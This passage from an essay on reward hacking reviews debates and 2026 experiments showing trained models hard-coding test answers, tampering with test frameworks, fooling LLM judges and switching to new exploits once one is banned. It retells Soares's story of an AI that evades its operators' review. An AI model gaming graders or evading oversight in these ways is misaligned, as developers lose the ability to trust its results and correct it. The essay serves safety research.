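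Whether AlphaZero's scores represent reward or something that used to accompany reward doesn't matter for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Either way, if the rules forbid the move it rates highest, it will search the remaining moves and play the one with the best score. AlphaZero is therefore in effect an explicit maximiser with a gradient-trained network inside it, so the two categories overlap. But its programmers wrote the search, whereas the network with the levers had to learn to change its behaviour.

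### Where the two or three plans come from

Turner argued that most real decisions are safe from the worst effects of searching, because people compare only a few plans. Rohin Shah replied that a short list gives no safety by itself, because the two or three plans on it are presumably not random, so one has to ask what process produced them.

If an agent chooses among three plans that are already the top three of a million, the optimiser's curse makes the winner as overrated as the best of the whole million. Similarly, an employer who interviews the first three people to apply for a job is selecting from a small pool. But if a recruiter picked those three from a million applicants for their impressive references, the employer should expect some of the references to be too good to be true.

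A trained network partly resembles the recruiter. Training has shaped which plans it generates, and it tends to propose the kind that earned reward before. But it has not searched a million plans for the current task, so its proposals needn't exploit whatever errors a grader would make on that task. Shah's argument therefore requires a lot of training with a reward that contains the relevant mistakes. If tests accepted hard-coded answers throughout training, hard-coding may be among the first three plans the network proposes. A short list offers more of the safety Turner expected if no loophole ever earned reward.

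Shah argues more generally that an AI capable of difficult work must act on very strongly selected plans, and that any safety proposal has to explain why the selection favours good results over something slightly different. He asked why Turner's method of raising a boy who cares about hard work wouldn't instead produce a boy who cares about doing difficult things, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. Likewise, somebody who trains an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or for the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". An AI rewarded for that thought might fill the universe with clear quartz.

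Turner answered that an agent doesn't need perfect values, just as people love their mothers for decades without an exact definition of love. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he argues that values guide the optimising and are not its target. An agent that cares about learning will avoid plans that fool its own sense of what counts as learning, because such plans lead to less learning. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will look for plans that fool its own judgement, but it doesn't help much if the values are wrong to begin with. Shah thought mistaken values were dangerous because they guide the optimising. A network that cares about passing tests, and not about working programs, has no reason to regard hard-coded answers as a way of fooling itself.

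Another commenter defended Turner by distinguishing how an agent thinks from how its developers get it to think that way, and said that Turner's essay was about how the agent thinks. Shah accepted this reading, but said that a comparison between two proposals has to cover both questions. He seems right, at least about penalties, because developers use them to try to shape the agent. Even if a well-shaped agent would ignore loopholes, penalising loopholes might not produce such an agent.

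### Permitted steps to a forbidden result

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, an alignment researcher and colleague of Yudkowsky, imagines an AI that gradient descent has trained against deceiving its operators. The penalty has worked, and the AI has developed internal mechanisms that detect deceptive thoughts as they begin and shut them down. Soares describes how the AI could still deceive its operators.

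The AI is trying to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by humans. One batch becomes very long. Before sending it, the AI checks for problems by simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simpler version, a method that has worked well recently. It notices that unusually long instructions have caused delays before, and that the delays grow faster than the length. It calculates a chance of more than 1 per cent that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

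The delays actually happen because the operators read long instructions before deciding whether to reject them. The AI has no record of any rejection, because the programmers deliberately kept it from learning from cases in which humans interrupted it. It also can't ask how to avoid review by the operators, because its training suppresses that thought. But it can still think that there is an obstacle and that it should look for a way around it. No one could train away such a general reaction without making the AI useless.

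The AI tries to shorten the instructions and fails. It also studies past delays and finds they depend on how novel the instructions are and what kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. Then its reasoning keeps stopping, because the next thoughts are too close to deception. The part of the AI that monitors its thinking detects the interruptions, treats them as a fault, and restarts the line of reasoning, which stops again.

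The AI then tries a related method, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the situation as a graph, a network of points joined by weighted lines, as it has done for strategy games and for routing traffic through computer networks. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights of their lines reflect how carefully each operator tends to check the AI's work. The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the large one. The mechanisms that detect deception have never operated on graphs, and making them do so might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic. The AI has found a way round its operators without having any thought that it recognises as deceptive.

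As Soares continues the story, the AI translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that it already had all the facts it needed but could not think about them normally. It therefore begins to investigate its blocked thoughts and repair them as though they were faults.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. He claims that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's local aims, and that this is a fact about the world which a capable reasoner could discover in many ways. Training can remove the most direct way with little loss, but it can't remove every indirect one, because those consist of skills the AI needs for its work. He adds that deceptive behaviour may not change gradually, even though gradient descent changes a network in small steps. A general skill can develop slowly on harmless problems and then produce deception the first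 time the AI applies it where deception would serve its aims.

This is the nearest unblocked strategy argument applied to thoughts, with the trained aversion in place of the designers' ban. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, read a draft and asked why the nearest strategy that escaped the aversion would be a translation into graphs rather than something much more mundane. Soares admitted the question was fair.

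As a mundane example, suppose a programming model has a trained aversion to cheating on tests. Its function is too slow to pass, so it stores results that the program needs often. It computes the results for the most common inputs in advance so that the program starts quickly. To save time, it copies them from an existing file, which happens to be the file of expected answers. Storing results, computing them early and reusing existing data are all ordinary practices, but together they amount to hard-coding the answers.

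The argument requires much more than selection, whether or not it involves graphs. The network must be able to combine skills in ways its training didn't cover, and it must keep working at an obstacle after its first attempts fail. Soares gives his AI both abilities from the start, which is reasonable for a system that can do original engineering. His story therefore shows what run-time search could do to a trained aversion, but not that every gradient-trained policy has such a search.

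The translation step is also doubtful. To draw the graph, the AI has to describe how the operators behave, and that seems close to the thoughts its training suppresses. Soares could reply that the AI records only a correlation between operators and delays, without recognising, as we do, that the delays come from careful checking. The learned aversion would then have to be too narrow to cover a correlation that the AI's reasoning is broad enough to use. If the aversion and the reasoning rest on the same concepts, as Turner would expect, improving one might well improve the other.

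Soares proposes two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose aims would not benefit from deception, so that it would reach that conclusion however hard it considered the question. Or they could ensure that it never combines its skills in deceptive ways. He thinks the second is possible in principle but would require a deep understanding of how the AI reasons, not just a penalty for deception seen in training. He also warns that early success would be weak evidence, since a young system may have only the direct route to deception, which the penalty blocks. This makes his argument hard to refute with experiments on weaker models.

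### Reasoning in the service of restraint

One commenter thought Soares's AI was bound to fail because it used all its intelligence to solve the engineering problem and none to be honest. An AI that wanted to solve the problem and be honest would apply its general skills to both goals. It might look for subtle ways its plans could mislead the operators, and be glad to find and remove them. In Soares's story, such an AI would investigate the delays, discover that the operators were reading its instructions, and perhaps write a summary to help them.

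A second commenter doubted that penalties would produce an AI of this kind. Most of the reward in such training would come from solving the engineering problem, with some deductions for whatever the detectors recognised as deception. "Solve this problem" is also a more definite goal than "don't deceive", which covers a large and messy class of behaviour. The commenter expected the deductions to produce only reflexes against deception, which the AI would treat as obstacles once it began reflecting on them.

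The first commenter saw no reason why one desire had to defeat the other, and offered the example of an agent that maximises log A + log B, where A might be progress on the problem and B honesty. If the agent has a fixed amount of effort, and each quantity grows in proportion to the effort it gets, the agent will divide its effort equally. As B approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no finite amount of progress can make up for complete dishonesty. By contrast, an agent will accept a fixed penalty of 100 points whenever dishonesty gains it more than 100. The formula shows that a stable balance is possible, but not that training with penalties would lead to it. The commenter didn't claim that it would, and noted that punishing an AI for deception also punishes it for getting caught.

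The same commenter gave a reason why penalties in particular might fail. If penalties have made thoughts of deception unpleasant, asking whether a plan is deceptive will be unpleasant too, and the AI will tend not to ask. People avoid thinking about how their plans might fail for much the same reason. An AI could learn to overcome this tendency, as some people do, and rewarding it for acting well might avoid some of the difficulty. But the problem is severe for Soares's AI, because its training stops it from thinking about the operators' review at all. It therefore can't recognise that waiting for the right weekday would evade that review, even if it would have chosen to be honest had it known.

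## What a gradient update does when one behaviour is penalised

Critics and defenders agree that training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, but disagree about how much protection this gives. For a very simple policy, one can calculate how much. In the earlier programming task, honest work earns 0.6 on average, exploit A (deleting tests) 1.0 and exploit B (hard-coding answers) 0.95. The starting probabilities below are invented, so the calculation illustrates how the update works but is not evidence about any real network.

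### The push on each option

A language model gives each option a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. An option i with logit zᵢ has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The policy's average reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Gradient training changes each logit in proportion to how much r̄ would rise if that logit rose slightly. Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and reduces every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient on option i's logit:

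∂r̄/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The term in brackets is the option's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The factor pᵢ appears because an option can influence training only when the policy produces it. An explicit maximiser ranks options by rᵢ, regardless of pᵢ.

Suppose the policy initially does honest work in 89.9 per cent of attempts, A in 10 per cent and B in 0.1 per cent. The average reward is 0.640. A's reward is well above that, so training makes A more common and honest work less common. The developers then add a penalty that cuts A's reward to 0, and the average falls to 0.540.

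| Option | Starting probability | First push without the penalty | First push with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.899 | −0.0363 | +0.0536 |
| Exploit A | 0.100 | +0.0360 | −0.0540 |
| Exploit B | 0.001 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |

With the penalty, B has the highest reward of the three behaviours, but the first update pushes the policy towards honest work about 130 times as strongly as towards B. Although B's advantage is nearly seven times that of honest work, honest work occurs 899 times as often.

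Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolate the effect of the penalty by training two models on mathematics problems, punishing wrong answers without rewarding right ones. The models improved, often matching models trained with standard methods. The paper's explanation is that when training punishes an option the model has just produced, the logits of the other options rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so probability moves towards answers that were already likely. This favours the critics if the model's other habits are mostly honest, but if its second most common habit is another exploit, most of the freed probability goes to that exploit.

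The size of the penalty also affects gradient training differently from the maximiser. A deduction of 0.06 is enough to make the maximiser abandon A, but it leaves A with a reward of 0.94, still far above the average, so gradient training continues to make A more common. A starts to decline only when the deduction exceeds about 0.4. Increasing the penalty beyond that point continues to change the update. If A's reward were −10, the push towards honest work would be about 676 times the push towards B.

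### How B can still win

B's logit rises from the first update, but the logit of honest work rises much faster, so B's probability falls. With exact updates and a step size of 1, its probability drops from 1 in 1,000 attempts to roughly 4 in 100,000 after about 20,000 updates. It then recovers, and after about 75,000 updates B accounts for half of all attempts.

B recovers because the advantage of honest work was temporary. As long as the policy sometimes chooses A and earns nothing, the average reward stays below 0.6 and honest work is better than average. Once A has almost disappeared, honest work is about average and only B is better. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives a condition for the turning point when one mediocre option dominates. Applied to these rewards, the condition implies that B begins to gain on honest work when B is about 0.86 times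 as common as A.

They also give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the policy starts with 94 per cent of its probability on the worst option, 5 per cent on the second best and 1 per cent on the best. Ordinary policy-gradient training moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the policy eventually converges to the best option in problems of this kind, and that its shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 5/(tc²), where c is the lowest probability the best option has had so far. If c is ten times smaller, this bound takes a hundred times as many updates to fall to the same level.

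The defenders are therefore right about unlimited training on this simple policy, but the critics may be right about a run of realistic length. B also returns only if it earns a higher reward than honest work. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training algorithm and finds that, among equally good options, the one with the highest starting probability takes over. An option with a starting probability of exactly zero never appears. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but an extremely rare option may never be sampled in a finite number of attempts.

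### When exploits share a parameter

The example so far assumed that training could adjust each logit separately. A real network computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update aimed at one option usually changes others. We can represent this by adding a shared quantity s, a general willingness to cheat, to the logits of both A and B, which also keep their own separate components. The push on s is the sum of the pushes on the two exploits, −0.0540 + 0.0004 = −0.0536. B's logit now receives both its own push of +0.0004 and the shared push of −0.0536, so penalising A lowers B's logit too.

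Even a weak connection has this effect at first. If s affected the logits a tenth as strongly, its influence would fall to a hundredth of what it was, because the weaker connection reduces both the push on s and the effect of s on the logits tenfold. The result would be −0.0005, which still outweighs B's own push.

This is class generalisation in its simplest form, but it lasts only while A is common enough for its penalties to outweigh the rewards for B. Once A's probability falls below about 58 per cent of B's, the push on s becomes positive, and further training would slowly restore the tendency to cheat. Stopping training before that point would leave a policy that cheats less in both ways.

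If deleting tests relied on the same weights as legitimately editing them, a penalty for deletion would also make legitimate edits less common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training that penalises only those wrong answers that an audit has exposed. Whether this reduces wrong answers in general depends on gradient alignment, meaning whether the weight changes that make audited errors rarer also make the others rarer. The paper shows that a simple penalty can suppress correct answers as well, and it adjusts the update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising as fast as it otherwise would at that moment.

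They tried the adjusted penalty on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass the check by copying it. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the adjusted penalty, 97.2 per cent were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent when they audited a random quarter. A penalty therefore doesn't have to catch every instance of a trick to suppress it. But the audited and unaudited cheats were mostly the same trick, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a penalty on one exploit would suppress a different one.

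### When the detector misses some cases

The formula also applies to concealment. Suppose the detector recognises A in 9 per cent of all attempts and misses it in another 1 per cent, where A takes a less obvious form and still earns a reward of 1.0. The first push on the concealed form is +0.0045, about eleven times the push on B. Its probability still falls at first, because honest work gains faster, but it takes over after several hundred updates instead of about 75,000. If the detector missed about two-fifths of A's occurrences, the concealed form would become more common from the first update.

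These figures assume that training can adjust the two forms of A separately. If the network can't tell them apart, training raises or lowers both together, and the policy does less of both as long as the average reward for A is below the average for all attempts. For that to happen in this example, the detector would have to catch A just over 40 per cent of the time. Concealment is therefore most likely to grow when the network can distinguish the concealed form and already produces it fairly often.

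Developers could not discover the concealed form by studying the training records more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that a checker's mistakes can't be detected from those records, because the samples, rewards and updates would be the same if the wrongly accepted answers were correct. To reliably reduce wrongly accepted answers without also reducing correct ones, developers need extra information, such as audits or knowledge of the task that rules out some answers.

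### Predicting the first exploit

The formula multiplies probability by reward, which suggests a way to predict which exploit a real model will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested one such prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using language models as judges. The judge checked a model's answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one and decided whether to accept it. Such judges may wrongly accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a statement that the answer is correct without any answer.

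Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns (its propensity) and how often the judge accepted it (its false-positive rate). They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers sampled in each training step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded instances per step. A pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 2.6.

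Their model, with 1.5 billion weights, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model, so that a pattern that easily fooled the judge was common in one version and rare in another.

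They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. In five runs it ranked highest on neither measure, only on their product.

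The three runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge on hard problems. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in any main run. On hard problems, nearly all the patterns above this level that failed to take off lost to one with a higher exposure in the same run. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began, as one would expect if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off. In the main runs, patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before taking off.

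Testing a judge alone is not enough, as a comparison of two related judges shows. One was a more accurate version of the other, but it accepted the lone brace on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one run.

The false-positive rate alone predicted exploitation almost as well as exposure did. If one picks an exploited and an unexploited pattern at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher about 97 per cent of the time, and the false-positive rate about 94 per cent. However, the 12 runs with exploitation came from only three seeded versions of the model, so they are not 12 independent tests. In six further runs, each with its own starting model, the researchers seeded two patterns, chosen so that one ranked higher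 on exposure and the other on either propensity or the false-positive rate. The pattern with higher exposure was exploited first in all six.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. Exposure counts the rewards a pattern will receive, but the effect of each reward depends on what the other answers earned.

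The researchers trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answered each problem eight times, and these eight answers formed a group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the group-normalised advantage, which replaces the plain difference rᵢ − r̄ in the update.

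If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of them has an advantage of only 0.35, while the rejected answer gets −2.47. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a fraction q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

In the first ten steps, vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. Because accepted answers were rarer on hard problems, an exploit that the judge accepted on one received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on an easy problem.

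The more basic reason is that training reinforces a pattern only if it scores above average. A trick that the judge accepts half the time scores well above average on hard problems but below average on easy ones, where training will tend to suppress it. Lyu and colleagues found that a score based on this expected advantage separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did, mainly because it was low for common patterns that gave no advantage on easy problems. The explanation is convincing, but the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with problems from a single source.

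Dividing by the standard deviation causes only part of the gap. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems, and describes a variant of the algorithm that omits it. Lyu and colleagues calculate that, without the division, an accepted answer to a hard problem would still have about twice the advantage of an accepted answer to an easy one. However, the division largely cancels the effect of harsher penalties. In a group with seven equally rewarded honest answers and one instance of A, the advantages are the same whether A receives a reward of 0 or −10.

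### What happened after a pattern was blocked

Four additional runs resemble the nearest unblocked strategy problem more closely. Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

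In two of these runs, the researchers masked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model hadn't exploited that pattern first in the original run, and masking it didn't change which pattern the model exploited. Only the other two runs blocked the exploit that the model had adopted. Both times the model adopted another one, and exploitation began just 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

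In one of these two, the substitute was the pattern with the second-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the researchers expected the model to imitate a system message telling the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted this pattern on 30 per cent of problems, but it was already accepting 26 per cent of the model's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not become common. The model instead began claiming to have analysed the problem with advanced algorithms, a pattern that ranked third by exposure.

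These results support part of each view. The defenders said that training could find a substitute without a goal or deliberate search, and here it did so quickly. The critics said that a substitute must already be part of the policy's behaviour, and without seeding there was no exploitation to redirect. The first substitute tends to be the exploit that the policy most often produces and the grader most often rewards, which need not be the best-scoring one or the one most like the banned exploit. Similarity may still matter indirectly, since a model that often makes one false claim of correctness may often make others. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how similar the patterns were.

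The advantage of a common exploit can be temporary, as in the example with B. In one of the runs with two seeded patterns, the judge accepted the lone brace on 69 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 per cent, but the model initially produced the brace more than four times as often. Use of the brace rose sharply at step 40, but "Thought process:" did the same at step 170 and had replaced the brace by the end. Late exploits like this appeared in six runs altogether, and each time the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first.

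Once an exploit fills most of the groups, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other patterns must beat. A different pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it. In another run with two seeded patterns, the model had stopped producing the one with the higher false-positive rate by the time the other filled most of the groups, and the other stayed dominant. Early training thus favours common exploits, while longer training favours exploits that the judge accepts more often, provided the model still produces them.

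The researchers blocked an adopted exploit in only two runs, and the substitutes were patterns they had planted themselves. Planting these patterns let them test cause and effect, but it gives little evidence of how often a model would acquire such habits from ordinary training data. The model was also small, and the researchers looked for only 14 known types of exploit in short mathematics answers. A larger model may discover exploits outside that list.

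## Experiments that ban one exploit after another

Other experiments from 2026 last longer than the runs with masked patterns. Each one closes exploits as they appear in training and records what the model does next. The model usually found more exploits, but the largest experiment also rewarded it for doing so.

### Turning loopholes into rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack, and trained a language model to score points in them. Thirty-two reproduce real rules, such as those on drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before anyone closed their known loopholes. The researchers kept the later amendments as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes. The last 20 move the same loopholes to invented worlds, so the model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

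The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in prose. In the airline system, for instance, a traveller earns a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. A second language model works out which actions the plan involves and how many points they earn. After each round of six plans, the prompt gains a new rule banning each successful exploit, and any plan that breaks a rule earns no reward. A standard run has ten rounds.

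Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that produce the same number of plans but never change the model's weights. One-pass sampling draws all 60 plans at once, without any new rules. Repeated prompting adds the new rules to the prompt after each round, as training does. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans so far.

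| Recall (per cent) | Real rules, first exploit only | Real rules, all exploits | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| One-pass sampling | 33.75 | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44 | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeated prompting | 31.87 | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight updates keep the search moving towards new weaknesses. The results for the first exploit make this effect look smaller. Reinforcement learning's first exploit covered 44 per cent of the known loopholes before anything was banned, and all its later exploits together added about 17 percentage points. One-pass sampling, which faced no bans, gained 20 points after its first exploit, although it also had more loopholes left to find.

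One exploit can cover so many loopholes because a plan may combine several tricks. In the airline system, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. Its tricks included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, carrying only hand luggage to make it possible to skip the last flight, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. High recall is therefore weak evidence that a model moved from a banned exploit to a permitted one.

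Reinforcement learning did worse than one-pass sampling in the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues note that each of these systems has one concentrated loophole, so a long search can add little. But the systems with planted loopholes have the same structure, and reinforcement learning was about eight points ahead in those. The model's familiarity with the real rules may explain some of reinforcement learning's success with them. In the drug-patent system, the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which American law dealt with them, from one that Congress closed in 2003 to practices that pending bills would restrict. A model that had read about drug patents might produce that sequence without learning anything from the bans.

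### A reward for beating the record

The reward in these experiments also encouraged the model to keep looking for higher-scoring plans. A plan that obeyed the rules received 0.5, or 1 if it beat the highest score so far, plus up to 1 more according to its rank among the plans in its round. The prompt also included an instruction to aim for a high score. An honest plan that only matched the previous best could never receive the extra 0.5 for a new high score, and it ranked below any exploit that the rules had missed. The experiments therefore show what happens when designers ban exploits but continue to reward the highest remaining score. Many real tasks have a maximum score instead. For example, a program that passes all its tests can't score any higher.

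Ordinary training may show much less variety. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes 20 separate training runs in an ice hockey video game, with no bans between them. Every run ended with one of two ways of beating the goalkeeper. The developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper before this method could find a third exploit.

But the bonus for beating the record can't explain all the loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the real systems. In the airline system, the highest score came in the first round, so no later plan can have earned the bonus. The run still produced 65 distinct loopholes, so ranking the plans and banning the successful ones was apparently enough to keep new ones coming. The other four runs produced between 12 and 64.

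Liu and colleagues found that some later plans in the drug-patent and credit-card systems kept the old exploit and changed only how they described it. They blame the bans, many of which addressed the visible form of an exploit and not the mechanism behind it. This closely fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since the new plans differed from the old ones by about the minimum needed to escape the ban. But a language model wrote the bans one at a time, each in response to the exploit that had just succeeded, and a regulator who understood the mechanism might have needed far fewer.

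In four of the five long runs, the pass rate in the final round was zero. If this means that no plan satisfied the rules, the patches eventually blocked the exploits, but also every honest plan the model wrote. By then the drug-patent system had 58 new rules.

Liu and colleagues also tested harsher penalties by multiplying all the negative terms in the scoring criteria by up to 20. The first loophole took longer to appear, but recall hardly changed, probably for two reasons. The reward depended on a plan's rank, so a larger deduction mattered only if it changed the order of the plans. The deductions were also for outcomes such as a suspended account, which a carefully planned exploit avoids. Similarly, the size of the penalty on A made no difference to the maximiser with three options once it had switched to B.

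General methods of restraining training did little better. In three of the systems, average recall was 0.70 without restraint. Making the model's sampling less random helped most, reducing recall to 0.57. KL penalties, which keep a model close to its starting point, left recall between 0.67 and 0.73, which is unsurprising because the untrained model was already writing exploits. The results are also noisy. For the rules on insider share sales, recall moved between 0.3 and 0.6 with no trend as the KL penalty grew. Liu and colleagues advise reading these negative results narrowly.

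### Closing two exploits out of three

A simpler experiment found substitution without a bonus for new records. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The model could cheat in three ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program early, or tampering with the test framework's configuration file. Once the model was cheating in about 40 per cent of its attempts, the researchers made copies and continued training each one with only one of the three exploits still open.

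In every copy, cheating shifted to the remaining exploit. After 60 more steps, that exploit appeared in 49 to 61 per cent of attempts, depending on which one the researchers had left open. When they closed none, cheating of all kinds levelled off at about 65 per cent, so closing two of the three exploits did little to reduce cheating overall.

This is good evidence that a patch can redirect a trained network even when nothing in the reward favours novelty. But the model had been cheating for some time before the patches, so training may only have made it do more of something it already did, which is the easiest kind of substitution for gradient training to produce.

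### Penalties for habits as they spread

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used repeated patching as a remedy. They trained a model to write counselling replies and short stories, which no test can prove correct. The reward came from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If the reward model overrates a superficial habit, the policy will adopt it everywhere. When trained on the reward model alone, the story-writing model ended up putting the word "galactic" into almost every story.

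Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may describe one bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every later response against the list of these habits, which the policy never sees, and each habit it finds lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. A penalty lapses when none of the responses sampled at a step triggers it.

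A penalty can have a narrow effect, as the counselling replies that opened with "Okay" show. With the reward model alone, their share rose from almost nothing to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until step 47, when a penalty against conversational filler was added that quotes "Okay, so" as an example. Five penalties were already in force by then. Several of them also targeted padding, such as restating the client's words at length, but they had not stopped replies from opening with "Okay".

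Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. Gradient updates partly explain this persistence, because they push less against a behaviour as it becomes rarer. But that applies to every habit, so something else must have sustained the common ones. The reward model may have given them higher rewards, which would explain both why they spread and why a deduction of 0.5 didn't eliminate them.

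Five of the 20 penalties in the counselling run, which appeared at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, were for explaining at length, without being asked, why a technique works or a symptom matters. This could be the nearest unblocked strategy problem, with the policy shifting to a new form of lecture each time. Alternatively, a single habit may have survived at a low rate and been described in several ways, although the method includes a check meant to reject duplicates.

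Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies in which only the worse reply had any of the listed habits, and started again with the retrained reward model. The policy learned to exploit that one too. They describe the new habits as mostly different from the old, but at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier ones, including asking several questions at once and restating what the client has said. The policy also began ending conversations with fragments such as "Night.", which is nearly the opposite of padding. The retrained reward model may have learned to penalise long replies so heavily that it overrated very short ones.

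Even so, the penalties helped. Late in training, the policy trained on the reward model alone averaged 3.39 on MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model grades simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6. The policy trained with Dynalize averaged 3.84. The policy without penalties had peaked at 3.69 before declining, so adding penalties worked better than stopping training at that peak would have. By the end, replies from the policy without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Quality would not have improved if an equally harmful substitute had replaced each penalised habit.

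Four of the five researchers work for Sword Health, a healthcare company, and three of them also helped to create MindEval. The counselling experiment used the company's private conversations and a proprietary reward model, so outsiders can't easily repeat it. It also compares only two single runs, but two other language models graded the same conversations and found gaps at least as large. The story-writing experiment used public data and a public reward model, and the penalties raised its late benchmark score from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100.

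### When patching stops

A series of patches can also end. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding tasks in which the policy could earn the reward by finding a published fix instead of working one out. The developers had a separate agent search the tasks for such exploits, and it found many that they had never seen in training. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent found none in any of the tasks.

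*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar problem. In one early run, more than two-fifths of the rewarded attempts on one set of coding tasks had used leaked solutions. The team removed the leaks and protected the test files. On another set of tasks, a lenient grader let invalid tool calls through, and training repeatedly collapsed. After the team gave malformed calls zero reward and tightened other checks, training remained stable for the next 100 steps.

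These repairs had an advantage over penalties on a style of writing, because deleting a leaked solution blocks every way of reading it, including ways nobody has thought of. A penalty for opening with "Okay" still allows every other empty opening. The result for MiMo-V2.6 also depends on how good the searching agent was, since a more capable policy might find an exploit the agent missed. But the developers could find several exploits before the policy had learned any of them, instead of waiting for training to reveal each one.

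### Exploits that return after a retreat

An exploit that has disappeared may come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code. An attempt earned 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 if the program passed all the tests.

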